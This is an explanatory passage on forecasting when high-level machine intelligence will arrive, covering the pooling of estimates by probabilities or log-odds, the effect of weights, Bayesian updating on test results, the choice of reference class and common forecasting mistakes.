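| Correlation | Effective number of forecasters | A 20% belief becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 24% |

Adding more forecasters of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 1.7 when r is 0.6. A thousand such forecasters would raise the belief to 27%, compared with 26% for ten. After the first ten, adding one forecaster who uses different evidence helps more than adding another 990 of the same kind.

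Nobody can measure r directly for human-level AI yet, because each forecaster's error depends on the arrival date, which is still unknown. One can still check which sources the forecasters cite. If eight of ten rely on the same two surveys, it is safer to treat them as two or three sources.

Ten predictions with a correlation of 0.6 would raise the starting figure from 10% to 14%. The worked estimate leaves it at 10% because the next step adds a survey of AI researchers, and public forecasters draw on much the same opinions. Counting both would use the same evidence twice.

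### Two ways to pool

Three estimates go into the pool. The first is 10%, from the history of AI research. The second is 21%, from a curve fitted to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The third is 50%, the chance of HLMI arriving in the 2030s according to a hypothetical forecaster who extends measured trends in AI ability.

The simplest method is to average the probabilities, giving each estimate p a weight w, with weights that add up to 1:

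pooled p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

With equal weights, the answer is 27%.

The other common method averages the log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃/(1 − p₃))

The three odds are 0.111, 0.266 and 1, and their logarithms are −2.20, −1.32 and 0. The logarithms average −1.17, which corresponds to odds of 0.31 and a probability of about 24%.

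The methods differ more when one estimate is very low, because averaging log-odds lets one very confident sceptic almost override the rest of the group. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the chance of an event at 10% and 1%, when the listener has no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. If the historical estimate for HLMI were 0.01% instead of 10%, averaging probabilities would give 24%, but averaging log-odds would give 3%.

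Whether that is a fault depends on what the sceptic knows. Averaging probabilities makes most sense when one of the estimates is right and nobody knows which, as with models that rest on contradictory assumptions. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when every forecaster has considered the whole question and an extreme answer reflects strong evidence. Log-odds averaging has scored better on large sets of settled forecasts, but nobody has such a set for fifteen-year forecasts about AI. The three estimates for HLMI look more like rival models, since the first assumes that AI's present abilities don't matter and the third relies on them. That favours averaging probabilities, which gives 27%, though the three-point gap between the two methods is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

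One practical advantage of pooling log-odds is that the result is the same whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose everyone agrees that the evidence doubles the odds. Pooling the log-odds of the three estimates gives 38% in either order. Averaging the probabilities gives 40% if the estimates are updated first and 43% if they are pooled first.

Their drawback is that the answer depends on how one divides the future. Pooling "in the 2030s" against "not in the 2030s" gave 24%. Suppose the three sources also give probabilities for the years before 2030.

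| | Before 2030 | 2030–2039 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 4% | 10% | 86% |
| Survey | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| Trends | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Average of probabilities | 17% | 27% | 56% |
| Log-odds method for three outcomes | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The three-outcome version of the method multiplies the estimates in each column, takes the cube root, and scales the results to add up to 100%. It gives the 2030s 27% instead of 24% from the same estimates. The table also gives the chance of HLMI *by* the end of 2039, which is 44% if we average the probabilities.

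### Changing the weights

Equal weights are a choice like any other. The next table gives half the weight to each source in turn.

| Weights for history, survey and trends | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 27% | 24% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 23% | 19% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 26% | 23% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 33% | 29% |

The results range from 19% to 33%. Using Davidson's 4% instead of Laplace's 11% as the historical estimate gives 25% or 18% with equal weights, depending on the method. With half the weight on that estimate, the result can be as low as 13%.

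The invented trend forecaster's estimate affects the combined estimate most. Without it, history and the survey together give 15% or 16%. Most of the disagreement about HLMI in the 2030s is therefore about whether someone can justify a figure like 50% from trends, and how much weight that figure deserves.

Good forecasting scores are one reason to give a source more weight, but short-range scores have so far not distinguished forecasters who expect AGI soon from those who expect it late. Reporting the answers under several sets of weights is therefore better than defending one set.

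### Adding new evidence once

The surveyed researchers answered in October 2023, before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and passed several other tests years ahead of forecasts. The historical estimate excludes such results by design, while the trend forecaster has already used them. The new evidence should therefore change the survey and historical estimates but not the trend forecaster's.

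The survey estimate also needs correcting for the time that has passed. About 7 of its 17 percentage points for the years before 2030 were for the three years since the survey. Removing them and scaling up the rest to total 100% gives about 10% before 2030, 23% in the 2030s and 67% for later or never.

How far the test results should change the survey estimate depends on how likely they would have been if HLMI were still far away. People who think tests are a poor guide to real work would say that AI could easily have passed them whether or not HLMI was near, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Others think such results would be surprising unless HLMI were near. The next table applies three views to the survey estimate, using invented percentages for how likely the test results were in each case.

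| View of the test results | Likely if HLMI comes before 2030, in the 2030s, or later | Before 2030 | 2030–2039 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They reveal little about HLMI | 80%, 80%, 80% | 10% | 23% | 67% |
| They are a moderate guide | 80%, 60%, 30% | 19% | 33% | 48% |
| They are a close guide | 90%, 20%, 5% | 53% | 27% | 20% |

In the second row, for example, one multiplies 10% by 80%, 23% by 60% and 67% by 30%, then scales the three products so they add up to 100%.

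The chance of HLMI by the end of 2039 rises steadily from 33% to 80% as the view of the tests becomes more favourable. The chance that it arrives *in* the 2030s rises from 23% to 33% and then falls to 27%, because strong evidence of fast progress moves much of the probability to before 2030.

On the moderate view, the historical estimate rises from 10% to 17% and the survey estimate rises to 33%. Averaging these with the trend forecaster's 50% gives 33% using probabilities and 32% using log-odds. On the view that tests reveal little, the averages are 28% and 24%, respectively.

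With equal weights, the estimated probability of HLMI arriving in the 2030s is therefore about 24–33%. Also varying the weights and the historical estimate widens the range to 13–38%. All of these estimates are below 50%, but a different trend forecaster could change that. If the trend forecaster gave a probability of 90% instead of 50%, the average would be 47% with equal weights and the moderate view.

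The AI Impacts survey gives a rough check on the size of the update. If its curve kept the same shape, the probability researchers gave the 2030s rose from 21% in October 2023 to 26% in December 2024. Some of that rise only reflects the fourteen months that passed, and different people answered each time, but the comparison suggests that researchers' views moved by only a few points a year.

### Past failures or present trends

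People who start from past failures argue that ambitious technologies usually take much longer than their supporters expect, and that confidence has been a poor predictor of success. Every forecast that human-level AI would arrive by a date now past has been wrong. Forecasters in the 1960s also found steeply rising charts convincing, but most of the impressive results they extrapolated from led to something narrower than they had hoped.

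Those who forecast from trends reply that nobody predicts the number of transistors on a chip by asking how often inventions succeed. Davidson agrees that his prior is not worth using when a better measure exists. If people can tell how much of the necessary progress has been made and how fast it is continuing, they can extrapolate from that. People also do not need a prior for a new phone's release date after the maker has announced it.

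The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI has such a measure. Computing power does, and it is reasonable to extrapolate the price of a given amount of it to 2033. For HLMI, many test scores are rising, but there is no agreed score on any test that would show machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The trend can still count as evidence, as in the previous step, without entirely replacing the starting probability.

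Seventy years of failure to build AGI is weaker evidence against its arriving soon than it may seem. Someone who gave AGI a 1/1000 chance of being developed in the first year of research would have lowered that annual chance only to 1/1064 after 64 years without success. Davidson concludes that a probability much below 5% by 2036 comes mainly from believing at the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Anyone who gives such a low probability should defend that initial belief rather than point to the record of failures.

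Laplace's rule also has a popular form, which gives sensible answers only when nothing else useful is known. It is that anything that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again, which would mean that AI research needs another seventy years. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. Nobody expects it to come down next month, because people know how long buildings last.

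The choice of reference class is the easiest place to introduce bias, often unintentionally. One person might compare HLMI with the 15 expired forecasts of human-level AI. None came true, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of 1/17, or 6%. Another might compare it with the computer and communication forecasts from 1967 and start at about 80%. Both could call their starting points base rates, and none of the later steps would reconcile them. The 15 forecasts were also all about the same event, so they are closer to one independent failure than to 15.

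A person can also get the date they want by choosing which trend to extend, such as AI scores in mathematics and programming for an early date or the spread of driverless cars for a late one.

A fair test of a forecasting method is to apply it to a technology one doesn't believe will arrive. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that Davidson's prior should work equally well for other technologies in his reference classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Someone who accepts 10% for HLMI but rejects 10% for mind reading is using other evidence, and should say what it is. Davidson's third reference class provides a similar check, because it involves estimating how many transformative technologies would arrive in a decade if every field had the same chance.

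It also helps to write down several reference classes before looking up their rates, including at least one that seems likely to give an unwelcome answer, and to publish the result for each. Davidson did this with four classes, and he considered the one with the best data the least relevant. That will often happen, because events that are easy to count tend to be small and common.

### Common mistakes and their signs

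| Mistake | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Counting the same evidence twice | A survey raises the starting probability and then enters the pool as well |
| Counting heads | The estimate rises with every new quotation, although the people quoted cite the same sources |
| Confusing "by 2039" with "in the 2030s" | Adding the chance for the years before 2030 brings the total above 100%, or above the forecaster's own figure for 2039 |
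| Pooling different events | One input is about passing a Turing test and another is about doing every task |
| Using a success rate as a likelihood ratio | Someone multiplies the odds by 0.35 because 35% of old forecasts came true |
| Choosing the reference class afterwards | Only one class appears, and its rate matches what the author already believed |
| False precision | The answer has a decimal place, although reasonable weights change it by ten points |
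| Accepting evidence in one direction only | Good results raise the estimate, but bad results never lower it |

Raising a forecast after good news without lowering it after bad news is a mistake that is hard to notice in oneself, but arithmetic can expose it. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by the end of 2039 and an 80% chance that a new AI model will pass a difficult test. If a pass would raise their HLMI estimate to 45%, a failure must lower it to 20%, because 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%. Anyone who would raise the estimate after a pass but leave it at 40% after a failure should already have an estimate above 40%. Writing down both revised estimates before the result is known makes it much harder to explain a failure away.
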